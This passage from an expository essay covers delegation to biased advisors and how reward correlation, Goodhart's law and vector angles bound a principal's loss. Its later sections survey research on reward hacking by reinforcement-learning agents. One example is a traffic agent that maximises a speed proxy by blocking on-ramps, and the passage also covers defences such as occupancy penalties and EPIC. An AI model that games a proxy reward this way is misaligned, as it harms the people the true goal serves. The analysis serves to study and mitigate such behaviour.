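Under full delegation the same advisor would choose *s* + ε/3, and the principal's average error would be only a little over half of ε. The near-zero bias predicts well what he would do if he controlled the action, but not how well he can communicate.

### Bias that changes from state to state

Real advisors rarely want the same amount extra in every state. *Random Cap* (2026), like several other recent papers on delegation, assumes that they do. It describes constant bias as a more restrictive economic assumption than quadratic loss, which mainly keeps the mathematics manageable. If the bias depends on the state, it is a function *b*(ω) instead of a number, and two advisors can't always be ranked by bias.

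Dilmé's 2022 paper finds that, for small biases and a uniform state, the squared length of the intervals changes at a rate of 8*b*(ω) as ω rises. The intervals therefore get longer where the advisor wants to exaggerate and shorter where he wants to understate.

An advisor with a bias of *k*(ω − ½) pushes towards the extremes, while one with a bias of *k*(½ − ω) pulls towards the middle. Their biases are the same size in every state, and under full delegation the principal loses *k*²/12 with either advisor. But under cheap talk the principal loses about *k*/36 with the first and about *k*/18, twice as much, with the second. Scoring advisors by the average size of their bias would give these two the same score.

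Reducing the bias can even make communication worse. In Dilmé's example, a central banker's announcements guide private investors. The investors want investment to match current conditions, while the banker wants it to stay nearer its long-run level, so the banker's bias is upward when conditions are poor and downward when they are good. If the bias is proportional to 0.6 − ω, where ω is the state of current conditions, halving it in states below 0.6 cuts the investors' loss by 54%, but halving it in states above 0.6 raises their loss by 4%.

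The reason is that the intervals get longer up to 0.6 and shorter after that. The stronger the banker's wish to understate, the faster they can shorten. If that wish weakens, the long intervals from the middle of the range carry over into the high states, and the announcements there become vaguer. Dilmé proves that this can't happen if the bias has the same sign everywhere, or if it shrinks by the same proportion in every state.

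*Delegation without Priors* (2026) proves that under delegation, too, for any fixed set of permitted actions, an advisor with a smaller upward bias never does worse for the principal in any state. Suppose the more biased advisor picks *y* and the less biased one picks a lower action *x*. The less biased advisor could have picked *y*, so *y* is at least as far from his ideal as *x* is. The principal's ideal is lower still, so *y* is farther from her ideal than *x* is. The argument works one state at a time, so it also covers an advisor whose bias shrinks in some states and stays the same in others.

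The principal's loss also depends on the distribution of states. Under cheap talk with a small constant bias *b*, she loses about 0.27*b* if high states are more common (density 2ω) and about 0.33*b* if low states are more common (density 2(1 − ω)). Her initial uncertainty is the same in both cases, but when high states are more common, she already leans towards high actions within each interval, which partly satisfies the advisor.

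### When the better format depends on the bias

Many advisors give a number as well as a verbal judgement, and they often have to justify the number against some internal standard, as an analyst has to relate a price target to a valuation model. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) calls this standard an anchor. Only the advisor sees it, it tracks the state with some noise, and reporting a number far from it leaves the advisor worse off.

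In Bertomeu's main worked example, where the state and the noise are normally distributed, the principal's loss from an anchored number doesn't depend on the advisor's bias. A more biased advisor inflates the number by a larger but predictable amount, which the principal subtracts, leaving only the noise from the anchor. When the noise is as variable as the state and the reporting cost is 1, about 28% of her initial uncertainty, measured as variance, remains at every level of bias.

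Cheap talk has the opposite profile. It is nearly perfect at tiny biases and gets worse as the bias grows. At a bias of ½ in the same example, two verbal labels leave about 66% of the variance remaining. A hybrid, in which the advisor picks a label and then reports an anchored number, does better than either format alone.

When the bias is small enough, however, both parties prefer labels alone to the hybrid, and the hybrid to the number alone. Bertomeu proves this for a broad class of cases with a bounded state. The labels are already narrow, so adding a number gives little extra information within each one. The number also makes the higher label more tempting to an advisor near a boundary, so the labels have to be wider to keep him honest. The gain from the number and the harm from wider labels are both proportional to the square of the bias, but the harm is larger.

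The principal's payoff can jump while the advisor's bias stays the same, because it also depends on the penalty for departing from the anchor. If the penalty is zero, the number is just more cheap talk, and the advice is coarse. If it is positive but very small, there is an equilibrium in which the advisor inflates the number enormously, the differences between states become much larger than the noise in the anchor, and the principal learns the state almost exactly.

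## Correlation between the two utilities

The correlation between two quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't change when a constant is added to either quantity or when either is multiplied by a positive number. This makes it useful for comparing utilities, whose scale and starting point are arbitrary, but not for comparing actions, where an extra €500 is a real difference. An advisor with a constant additive bias of €500 always wants €500 more than the principal does, yet their ideal actions have a correlation of 1.

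Economists and AI researchers have computed correlations between three kinds of things:

- Ideal actions across states. Over many market conditions, how closely does the amount an adviser would like to see invested track the amount that is best for the investor?
- Utilities across options. In a single state, how closely do the adviser's scores for the available funds track the investor's?
- Rewards under a reference policy. Over the situations and trades that arise when someone follows an existing strategy, how closely do the two sets of scores agree?

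The correlation between the advisor's and the principal's utilities can differ a lot from the correlation between their ideal actions. In Ottaviani's investment example with a bias of ¼, the ideal actions have a correlation of 1, but the utilities have a correlation of only 0.46 when the state is ½ and every investment from 0 to 1 is weighted equally.

### Ideal actions that only partly agree

In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) model a principal whose ideal action is ω and an advisor whose ideal action is η. Without further information, both would choose the status quo, 0. Each loses the square of the distance between the action taken and their own ideal. The two ideals have the same variance, which we can set to 1, and a correlation of ρ.

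Under full delegation the advisor chooses η, so the principal loses

$$E[(\eta-\omega)^2] = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho).$$

If the advisor truthfully reports η and the principal chooses a multiple *k* of it, her loss is 1 + *k*² − 2*k*ρ. This is smallest at *k* = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ². If she ignores him and chooses 0, her loss is 1.

Delegating is therefore better than ignoring the advisor only if ρ is above ½. An advisor with ρ = 0.4 knows something useful, but he acts on it at full strength. The variance of his actions adds 1 to her loss, and the part of his movement that matches hers takes off only 0.8. We can separate the two effects by writing the loss under delegation as

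$$2(1-\rho) = (1-\rho^2) + (1-\rho)^2.$$

The first term is unavoidable if the advisor knows only η. The second is the loss from his overreaction. If he reported truthfully, the principal could remove this loss by giving the report less weight.

But discounting gives the advisor a reason to lie. If the principal responds to a report of η with ρη, the advisor will want to exaggerate in both directions. Deimen and Szalay show that in equilibrium he reveals only which interval η lies in, as in the Crawford–Sobel model, but the intervals can become arbitrarily narrow near the status quo, where the two sides agree. They solve the case in which the ideals follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. In the best equilibrium, the advisor's report conveys a fraction 1/(2 − ρ) of the variance in η, and the principal's loss is 1 − ρ²/(2 − ρ). If ρ is zero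 or negative, the report conveys nothing.

| Correlation ρ | Full delegation | Truthful report, discounted | Strategic talk (Laplace) | Ignoring the advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Delegation outperforms strategic talk once ρ exceeds ⅔. Close to perfect alignment, strategic talk adds about 1 − ρ to the unavoidable loss, while delegation adds only (1 − ρ)². The additive-bias model has the same pattern, but there the ratio of talk's loss to delegation's grows without limit as the bias shrinks. Here the unavoidable loss is large enough that the total loss from talk is never more than 1.5 times that from delegation.

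The crossing point depends on how often extreme disagreements occur. A message of only "up" or "down" removes 75% of the uncertainty about η if the ideals have a uniform distribution, 50% if they have a Laplace distribution, and 25% in a heavier-tailed example. Talk is therefore less useful when tails are heavy. By Deimen and Szalay's formulas, delegation overtakes talk at 0.8 in the uniform case and at 0.57 or below in the heavier-tailed one.

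The advisor in the top row of the table, with ρ = −1, wants the action −ω. He agrees with the principal whenever ω is 0, and if he were truthful, she could reverse the sign of his report. He is therefore less opposed to her than an adversary who would push the action as far from ω as he could.

A correlation of 1 doesn't guarantee alignment either. If the advisor's ideal action has standard deviation *s* and exceeds the principal's by *b* on average, the loss under delegation is

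$$b^2 + (s-\rho)^2 + (1-\rho^2),$$

and the correlation alone fixes only the last term. An advisor who always wants to react twice as strongly as the principal has ρ = 1 and *s* = 2. Delegating to him costs her 1, the same as ignoring him.

### An advisor who chooses what to learn

So far the advisor has known η exactly. In Deimen and Szalay's full model, he knows neither ideal action at first and decides how precisely to learn about each. The principal sees these choices but not what the advisor learns.

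Under delegation the advisor learns η perfectly and acts on it, so the principal still loses 2(1 − ρ). If he has to persuade her instead, learning η perfectly makes her discount his advice. In the Laplace case this discounting exactly offsets his gain from knowing η perfectly, so he does just as well by learning ω perfectly and η only roughly. He can choose how roughly to learn η so that the action he recommends is also the best one for her given his recommendation. She then follows his advice without discounting it and loses 1 − ρ, which is half her loss under delegation at every positive correlation below 1.

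This result contradicts the earlier one, that delegation is better above ⅔, because the advisor now studies different things under the two arrangements. It depends on the distribution. In the Laplace case, the advisor is indifferent between several ways of informing himself, and Deimen and Szalay assume that he picks the one best for the principal. With heavier tails he strictly prefers that one, because so much information would be lost in transmission if his advice were biased. With a uniform distribution he doesn't prefer it, since most of his information gets through even when his advice is biased. The result also requires that the principal can observe what he studies, since otherwise he has no incentive to study her interests.

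If the principal can see what the advisor has studied before deciding whether to delegate, and ρ is below ⅔, he learns just enough about her ideal action to make her willing to delegate. Her loss is 1 − ρ/2 when ρ is below ⅔ and 2(1 − ρ) when it is above. The slope of her payoff with respect to ρ therefore jumps from ½ to 2 at ⅔, so a small increase in ρ raises her payoff four times as much when the advisor is already well aligned as when he is poorly aligned.

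### Choosing the best of several options

Many advisors pick from a list instead of setting a quantity. Suppose an advisor chooses one of *n* options, and each option gives the principal *u* and the advisor *v*. The two utilities are jointly normal, with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ, and the options are independent of one another. We can then write

$$u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e,$$

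where *e* is noise that has nothing to do with *v*. The advisor picks the option with the highest *v*. His choice doesn't depend on the noise, so the noise still averages 0 for the option he picks, and the principal's expected payoff is

$$\rho \cdot E[\max(v_1,\dots,v_n)].$$

The expected maximum is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With ten options, the principal's expected payoff falls linearly from 1.54 at ρ = 1, through 0 at ρ = 0, to −1.54 at ρ = −1. Each drop of 0.1 in correlation therefore lowers the payoff by 0.154. At ρ = −1, *v* equals −*u*, so the measure includes the fully adversarial case.

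A random pick is worth 0, so delegation helps at any positive correlation. In Deimen and Szalay's model, it helped only above ½ because their principal has a safe action that beats acting on noise. If we give the principal here a safe option worth 0.77, she too should delegate only when the correlation ρ is above ½.

A longer list of options can make up for a weaker correlation between the advisor's utility and the principal's. An advisor with a correlation of 0.61 who chooses among a hundred options does as well for the principal as a perfectly aligned advisor who chooses among ten. If the correlation is negative, a longer list makes the outcome worse for the principal.

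The straight line requires only that the average *u* among options with a given *v* is ρ*v*, so it doesn't depend on normality. Deimen and Szalay's joint Laplace distribution also has this property, despite having heavier tails than the normal.

### When strong selection backfires

Suppose instead that the advisor and the principal assign the same values to 99% of options, and that these values follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% are traps, worth −3 to the principal and 5 to the advisor. The correlation between their utilities is still about 0.73.

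With ten options, there is a 10% chance that the list contains a trap, and the principal's expected payoff is 1.10. With a hundred options, the chance is 63% and her expected payoff is −0.98. With a thousand, the advisor almost always finds a trap, and she gets −3. Her expected payoff is highest with about eleven options. A correlation measures average agreement over the whole list, but the advisor picks only from the top of his own ranking.

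El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same problem without traps. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In their model, the score being maximised is *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the true goal and ξ is a discrepancy independent of it. If the standard deviation of ξ is ε times that of *G*, the correlation between *M* and *G* is 1/√(1 + ε²). They keep only the options with the highest *M* and work out what happens to *G* as the selection gets stricter.

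If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, stricter selection always helps. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between the two utilities among the remaining options falls towards zero, but very slowly.

If *G* is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error ξ is exponentially distributed, stricter selection eventually stops raising the average *G*. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so among options that clear a high enough threshold, the margin by which they clear it is independent of *G*. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the average *G* levels off at about 0.86 once selection is stricter than the top 14%.

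If ξ follows a power law, whose tail is heavier still, the average *G* of the options that clear the bar for *M* rises and then falls as the bar is raised. With a density that falls off as ξ to the power −3.5, the average is 0.64 when the bar is 2 but 0.52 when it is 10, barely better than the 0.5 from a random pick. An option with a low *G* needs a larger error to clear the bar, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the wider the margin by which it tends to clear. Among the options that clear the bar, those with higher scores therefore tend to have a slightly lower *G*.

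In this model, "harmful" means worse than moderate selection. As in the treatment example, selection can never do worse than a random pick if the discrepancy is independent of the goal. But a heavy-tailed discrepancy can change how the payoff depends on the correlation. If the discrepancy follows a power law and the advisor searches an enormous list, the principal gets close to the average *G* at any fixed correlation below 1, and close to the maximum at exactly 1. The payoff curve is continuous for any finite list, but it gets steeper near a correlation of 1 as the list grows, and in the limit it jumps there.

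El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of options than ε. That means no fewer than the top 49% at a correlation of 0.9, or the top 14% at 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. I would treat these as orders of magnitude. In the exponential case at 0.9, the plateau starts at 14%, not 49%. (Their theorem for that case gives a different figure because it sets the variance of the uniform goal to 1, when it is 1/12.)

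The tail of the goal's distribution matters as much as the tail of the discrepancy's. If both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores track the goal almost perfectly. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, selection eventually backfires, but sometimes only when it is very strict. In one example, where the correlation is about 0.99999, it backfires only when selection is stricter than about one option in four million.

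Outcomes can be much worse if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every level of *G*, but a heavier tail where *G* is lower. Even with an overall correlation arbitrarily close to 1, the average *G* falls without limit as selection gets stricter.

They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how quickly users become hooked on what it shows them. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designer's measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored best on the designer's measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a designer can choose a terrible version even when heavy-tailed noise isn't explicitly added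 to the model.

### Correlation under a reference policy

In reinforcement learning, designers often train an AI system on a proxy reward because they can't write down the true one. Letting the trained system act means fully delegating to an agent with a different objective. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its occupancy measure is the mix of states and actions it leads to.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy might be ordinary human driving, or a language model before its final stage of training. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

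In one simulation, the proxy for short commutes is the average speed of traffic. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a system that maximises average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway never have to slow down for merging traffic. Human drivers almost never do this, so blocking the on-ramps has almost no effect on the correlation measured on normal driving.

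To find how much the true reward can fall, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them *Z* (true) and *Z̃* (proxy). The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is *D* = *Z̃* − *rZ*, which has mean 0 and variance 1 + *r*² − 2*r*² = 1 − *r*² under the base policy.

Now switch to a new policy π. If μ₀ and μ are the two occupancy measures, the average of *D* becomes

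$$\sum D\,(\mu-\mu_0) = \sum \left(\sqrt{\mu_0}\,D\right)\frac{\mu-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\mu_0}} \le \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}, \quad \text{where } \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\mu_0}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, which says that a sum of products is at most the product of the two lists' lengths. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, and it is large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. Since *D* = *Z̃* − *rZ*, rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee:

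$$E_\pi[Z] \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(E_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the base policy, in standard deviations. The guaranteed improvement rises with the proxy reward and falls as the new policy departs further from the base policy. If the new policy does anything that the base policy never does, there is no guarantee.

A weaker correlation doesn't strengthen the guarantee, despite the factor 1/*r*, because the proxy reward can rise only if the policy departs from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee is at most (1 − √(1 − *r*²))/*r* times √χ², which is 0.63√χ² at *r* = 0.9 and 0.27√χ² at *r* = 0.5.

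Laidlaw and colleagues tested a training method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered this to −57,380, while training with the penalty raised it to −1,150. For a language model, the true reward was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 after training on the proxy alone, and 16.9 after training with the penalty. These results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

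What the penalty applies to also matters. A common alternative penalises differences in how the two policies act in each state, but in a simulation of insulin treatment it did no better than the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in behaviour, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Earlier work had already provided evidence that a positive correlation is not enough. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine proxies, most of which had a strong positive correlation with the true reward. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell for five of the proxies, sharply for four of them. These sharp drops differ from the jumps in a payoff curve discussed here, because the agent's capability varied while the proxy stayed the same.

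Even when a proxy leads to very bad behaviour, correcting its reward for a few transitions between states can be enough to restore the best behaviour (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*). If the base policy rarely makes those transitions, the correlation will be almost the same before and after the correction.

### Preparing for the worst reward with a given correlation

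In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) ask which policy has the highest worst-case true reward when the true reward could be any function with correlation *r* to the proxy.

The worst case has a simple form. Any such reward, after rescaling, equals *rZ̃* + √(1 − *r*²)*W*, where *W* has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the base policy. The new policy's proxy reward fixes the first part. An imaginary opponent then chooses *W* to be as low as possible wherever the new policy goes more often than the proxy alone would explain. This gives

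$$r\,E_\pi[\tilde Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - E_\pi[\tilde Z]^2}.$$

The example of choosing from a list allows a comparison with the earlier guarantee. Suppose the base policy picks an option at random, the new policy picks at random from the share α of options with the highest proxy scores, and the proxy is normal with *r* = 0.9. Then χ² = 1/α − 1.

| Share of options kept | True payoff if jointly normal | Guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case from Liu and colleagues |
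|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 2.40 | −1.86 | −1.78 |

The guarantee disappears when the share falls below about 4%. The payoff may still be excellent, but a correlation of 0.9 no longer rules out harm. The newer formula, from Liu and colleagues, gives a better figure in each row, but when the proxy reward has improved, both formulas are positive exactly when the proxy reward exceeds √((1 − *r*²)χ²). For a given policy and a known *r*, the newer formula can therefore strengthen a guarantee but can't create one.

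The two training methods lead to different policies. Liu and colleagues compared them in five simulated environments, with five training runs for each method. The figures below are in standard deviations from the base policy's average reward, and the worst cases exclude anything the base policy was never seen to do.

| Environment | Assumed *r* | True reward, earlier method | True reward, new method | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method |
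|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin treatment | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The new method has a better worst case than the earlier one in all five environments, but it earns less true reward in three of them. Some of the improvement comes from better estimation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the base policy, and the earlier method trained it too little. Training it properly, with no other change, improved the earlier method's worst case from −27.5 to −8.8 for insulin treatment and from −19,600 to −13,500 for traffic. In the tomato task, it was enough to beat the new method's worst case, at −1.09, although the new method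 spent less time in situations that the base policy had never encountered.

Every worst case in the table is negative, so at the assumed correlations none of these policies is guaranteed to beat the base policy, even though nearly all of them did.

Liu and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. This rules out many bizarre reward functions and shows which features the worst case depends on. Adding the assumption raised the true reward in the pandemic simulation from 1.3 to 3.7. But when they evaluated the policy with a feature missing from its training, the political cost of restrictions, its worst case over weighted sums fell from 0.65 to −0.17.

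Liu and colleagues assumed *r* in these experiments rather than measuring it. They trained policies at values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the best worst case. The results depend heavily on the value chosen. In traffic, the base policy's true reward was −1,004 before rescaling. The new method reached −750 with *r* = 0.3, but fell to −1,428 with *r* = 0.1 and −1,337 with *r* = 0.9, so those last two settings produced the reward hacking that the method is meant to prevent.

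They suggest estimating *r* instead, by finding the true reward for a sample of the base policy's states and actions. With a hundred such observations and an estimated correlation of 0.9, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. In the list example, a principal who wants to be safe even if the correlation is only 0.85 must keep at least the top 7% of options, compared with 4% if she knew it was 0.9. The interval assumes roughly normal data, so it is least reliable when the tails are heavy.

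## The angle between reward vectors

The correlation between two utilities is also the cosine of the angle between them, so we can draw the advisor's objective, the principal's objective and the available options in one picture. The shape of the set of options determines whether the principal's payoff falls smoothly or in jumps as the angle grows.

### Objectives as arrows, choices as points

With three possible outcomes, an objective is a list of three utilities and a choice is a list of three probabilities. The expected payoff is the sum of each utility times its probability, which is the dot product of the two lists. In a drawing, the objective is an arrow, or vector, and the choice is a point. The payoff is how far the point lies in the arrow's direction, times the arrow's length.

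Adding a constant to every utility changes no decision, so we first centre each list by subtracting its average. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. If outcome *i* has weight *p*ᵢ in the reference distribution, and we multiply each centred utility by √*p*ᵢ, then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\sum p_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum p_i (u_i-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum p_i (v_i-\bar v)^2}} = \rho,$$

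so θ is the arccosine of the correlation. As long as every outcome has some weight, the angle is 0° at the aligned extreme and 180° at the adversarial extreme.

Suppose the principal values A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and the advisor values them at 0, 9 and 10. With equal weights, the correlation between their values is −0.85 and the angle is 149°. The angle is less than 180° because the principal and advisor agree about some lotteries. If B has 80% of the weight and A and C have 10% each, the angle is 134°, so the angle depends on the reference distribution, just as the correlation does.

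### A disc and a square

Suppose each option has two attributes, such as the speed and comfort of a journey, so it is a point in a plane. The principal's and advisor's reward vectors are arrows of length 1 in that plane, and the advisor picks the option furthest in the direction of his own arrow.

Suppose both reward vectors have length 1 and the options form a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The advisor picks the point at the tip of his reward vector, so the principal's payoff is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. She loses only 1.5% of her best payoff at 10° and half of it at 60°.

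Suppose the options form a square with corners at (±1, ±1), so the advisor can set each attribute separately. The principal's reward vector points at 30°, which gives her weights of 0.866 and 0.5. Her best option is the corner (1, 1), worth 1.366. The advisor also picks a corner, and his choice changes only when one of his weights changes sign.

| Angle between the arrows | Disc | Square, advisor turned anticlockwise | Square, advisor turned clockwise |
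|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.966 | 1.366 | 1.366 |
| 45° | 0.707 | 1.366 | 0.366 |
| 75° | 0.259 | −0.366 | 0.366 |
| 135° | −0.707 | −0.366 | −1.366 |
| 165° | −0.966 | −1.366 | −1.366 |

Rotating the advisor's reward vector anticlockwise from the principal's does not reduce the principal's payoff until 60°, when the advisor's weight on the first attribute becomes negative. The payoff then drops to −0.366, and at 150° it drops again to −1.366. If the vector rotates clockwise, the weight on the second attribute becomes negative at only 30°, which cuts the payoff to 0.366, and the second drop comes at 120°. At 45° the principal loses nothing if the rotation is anticlockwise but loses 1 if it is clockwise, so the angle alone does not determine the payoff.

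The steps disappear if we average over principals whose reward vectors point in every direction. The average payoff on the square is then 1.273 cos θ, which has the same smooth shape as the payoff on the disc. The factor 1.273 is the square's perimeter divided by 2π.

### How much a small angle can cost

The payoff on the square jumps, but it can't fall far while the angle is small. Let *x* be the principal's best option and *y* the advisor's choice. The advisor likes *y* at least as much as *x*, so *v*·(*x* − *y*) is zero or negative, and subtracting it from the principal's loss can't make the loss look smaller:

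$$u\cdot(x-y) \;\le\; (u-v)\cdot(x-y) \;\le\; |u-v|\,|x-y| \;\le\; 2\sin(\theta/2)\,D.$$

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. The tips of two unit vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, and *D* is the diameter of the option set, the greatest distance between any two options. The loss is therefore at most 1.7% of *D* at 1° and 17% at 10°.

At a jump on the square, the advisor is indifferent between the old corner and the new one, so the edge between them is perpendicular to his arrow. The principal then loses the length of the edge times sin θ. Each edge has length 2, so she loses 1.732 at 60° and 1 at 30°. If her arrow pointed at 1° instead of 30°, an advisor turned slightly more than 1° clockwise would already pick a different corner, but she would lose only 0.035. A turn this small can reverse the advisor's preference about an attribute only if the principal hardly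 cares about that attribute.

These losses are small compared with the diameter, but they may not be small compared with the difference between the principal's best and worst payoffs. If the square is stretched so that the second attribute runs from −100 to 100, and her arrow stays at 1°, the same small turn lowers her payoff by 3.49, which is 64% of that difference. The loss is this large because the advisor can change the second attribute by 200 units, even though she cares little about each unit.

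Angles also depend on units. If we measure the second attribute in units a hundred times larger, the long rectangle becomes a square again, and the 1° turn becomes a 60° turn.

### Policies as points in a polytope

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts many times, and each action affects what it can do later. We can still describe a whole policy as one point by recording how often it takes each action in each state. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the occupancy measure

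$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count less. If *R* lists the reward for each action in each state, the policy's expected total reward is the dot product η·*R*.

Some lists of frequencies are impossible, because an agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. This gives one linear equation for each state:

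$$\sum_a \eta(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}\tau(s'\mid s,a)\,\eta(s,a),$$

where μ is the distribution of starting states and τ gives the probability of moving to each next state. Frequencies also can't be negative. As *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also sets out, these constraints enclose a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape like a square or a cube but possibly with many more dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Some corner is always optimal, so an agent that fully optimises its reward behaves like the advisor on the square, not the one on the disc.

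The polytope has fewer dimensions than the reward vector. With two states and two actions, there are four frequencies, but the polytope is a flat, two-dimensional figure. Any part of a reward vector at right angles to that figure doesn't affect how policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues therefore project both reward vectors onto the directions in which the polytope extends and measure the angle between the projections. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

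The projection removes two kinds of difference between reward functions:

- Potential shaping adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′, where Φ is any function of the state. It works like a deposit that the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving. Over an endless run the payments add up to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on the starting state.
- Redistribution changes how a reward depends on where an action leads, while keeping its average the same. If an action leads to two places with equal probability, rewards of 10 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 5 and 5. A reward for a move that never happens doesn't matter at all.

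The same bound on the loss applies here. Karwowski and colleagues note that the diameter is at most 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9. If the projected reward vectors have length 1 and are 5° apart, an agent that optimises the wrong one therefore loses at most 1.74.

### EPIC, for an unknown environment

To find the polytope, we have to know how the environment responds to actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, wanted a distance that did not require this knowledge. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so testing its behaviour reveals no fault. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's worst option.

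Their distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), takes two steps. It first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward function with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,\left(m(s') - \bar m\right),$$

where *m*(*s*) is the average reward for leaving state *s* when the action and the next state are drawn independently from chosen distributions, and *m̄* is the average of *m* over states drawn in the same way as the next state. If shaping raises Φ(*s*) by 1, the reward for leaving *s* falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving *s*, which the formula subtracts. The two changes cancel.

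EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a reference distribution of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Since ρ is cos θ, this distance equals sin(θ/2), which is half the distance between the tips of two unit vectors separated by angle θ. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scale, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite rewards.

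Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze. They computed the distance between several reward functions and the true one, using transitions from random exploration, an expert, and a mixture of the two. They then trained agents on each reward function and measured the true reward the agents earned.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixture | True reward after training |
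|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance was associated with good performance. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the real goal. Random explorers rarely reach that spot and experts almost never do, so their data make Mirage look nearly perfect. Data from the mixture reveal the problem because its agents get around the wall and then wander.

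The guarantee for EPIC reflects this dependence on the data. If an agent adopts the best policy for *R*_B instead of the best policy for *R*_A, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16K}{1-\gamma}\,\|R_A\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where *K* is large if either policy often makes transitions that are rare in the reference distribution. The bound holds for any environment in which *K* is finite, but it can be very loose. On a ten-by-ten grid with four actions and a uniform reference distribution over all conceivable transitions, *K* is 40,000 if the starting square is fixed and the moves are predictable. With γ at 0.9, the regret could then never be large enough to exceed the bound for a distance of 0.001, so even so small a distance would guarantee nothing.

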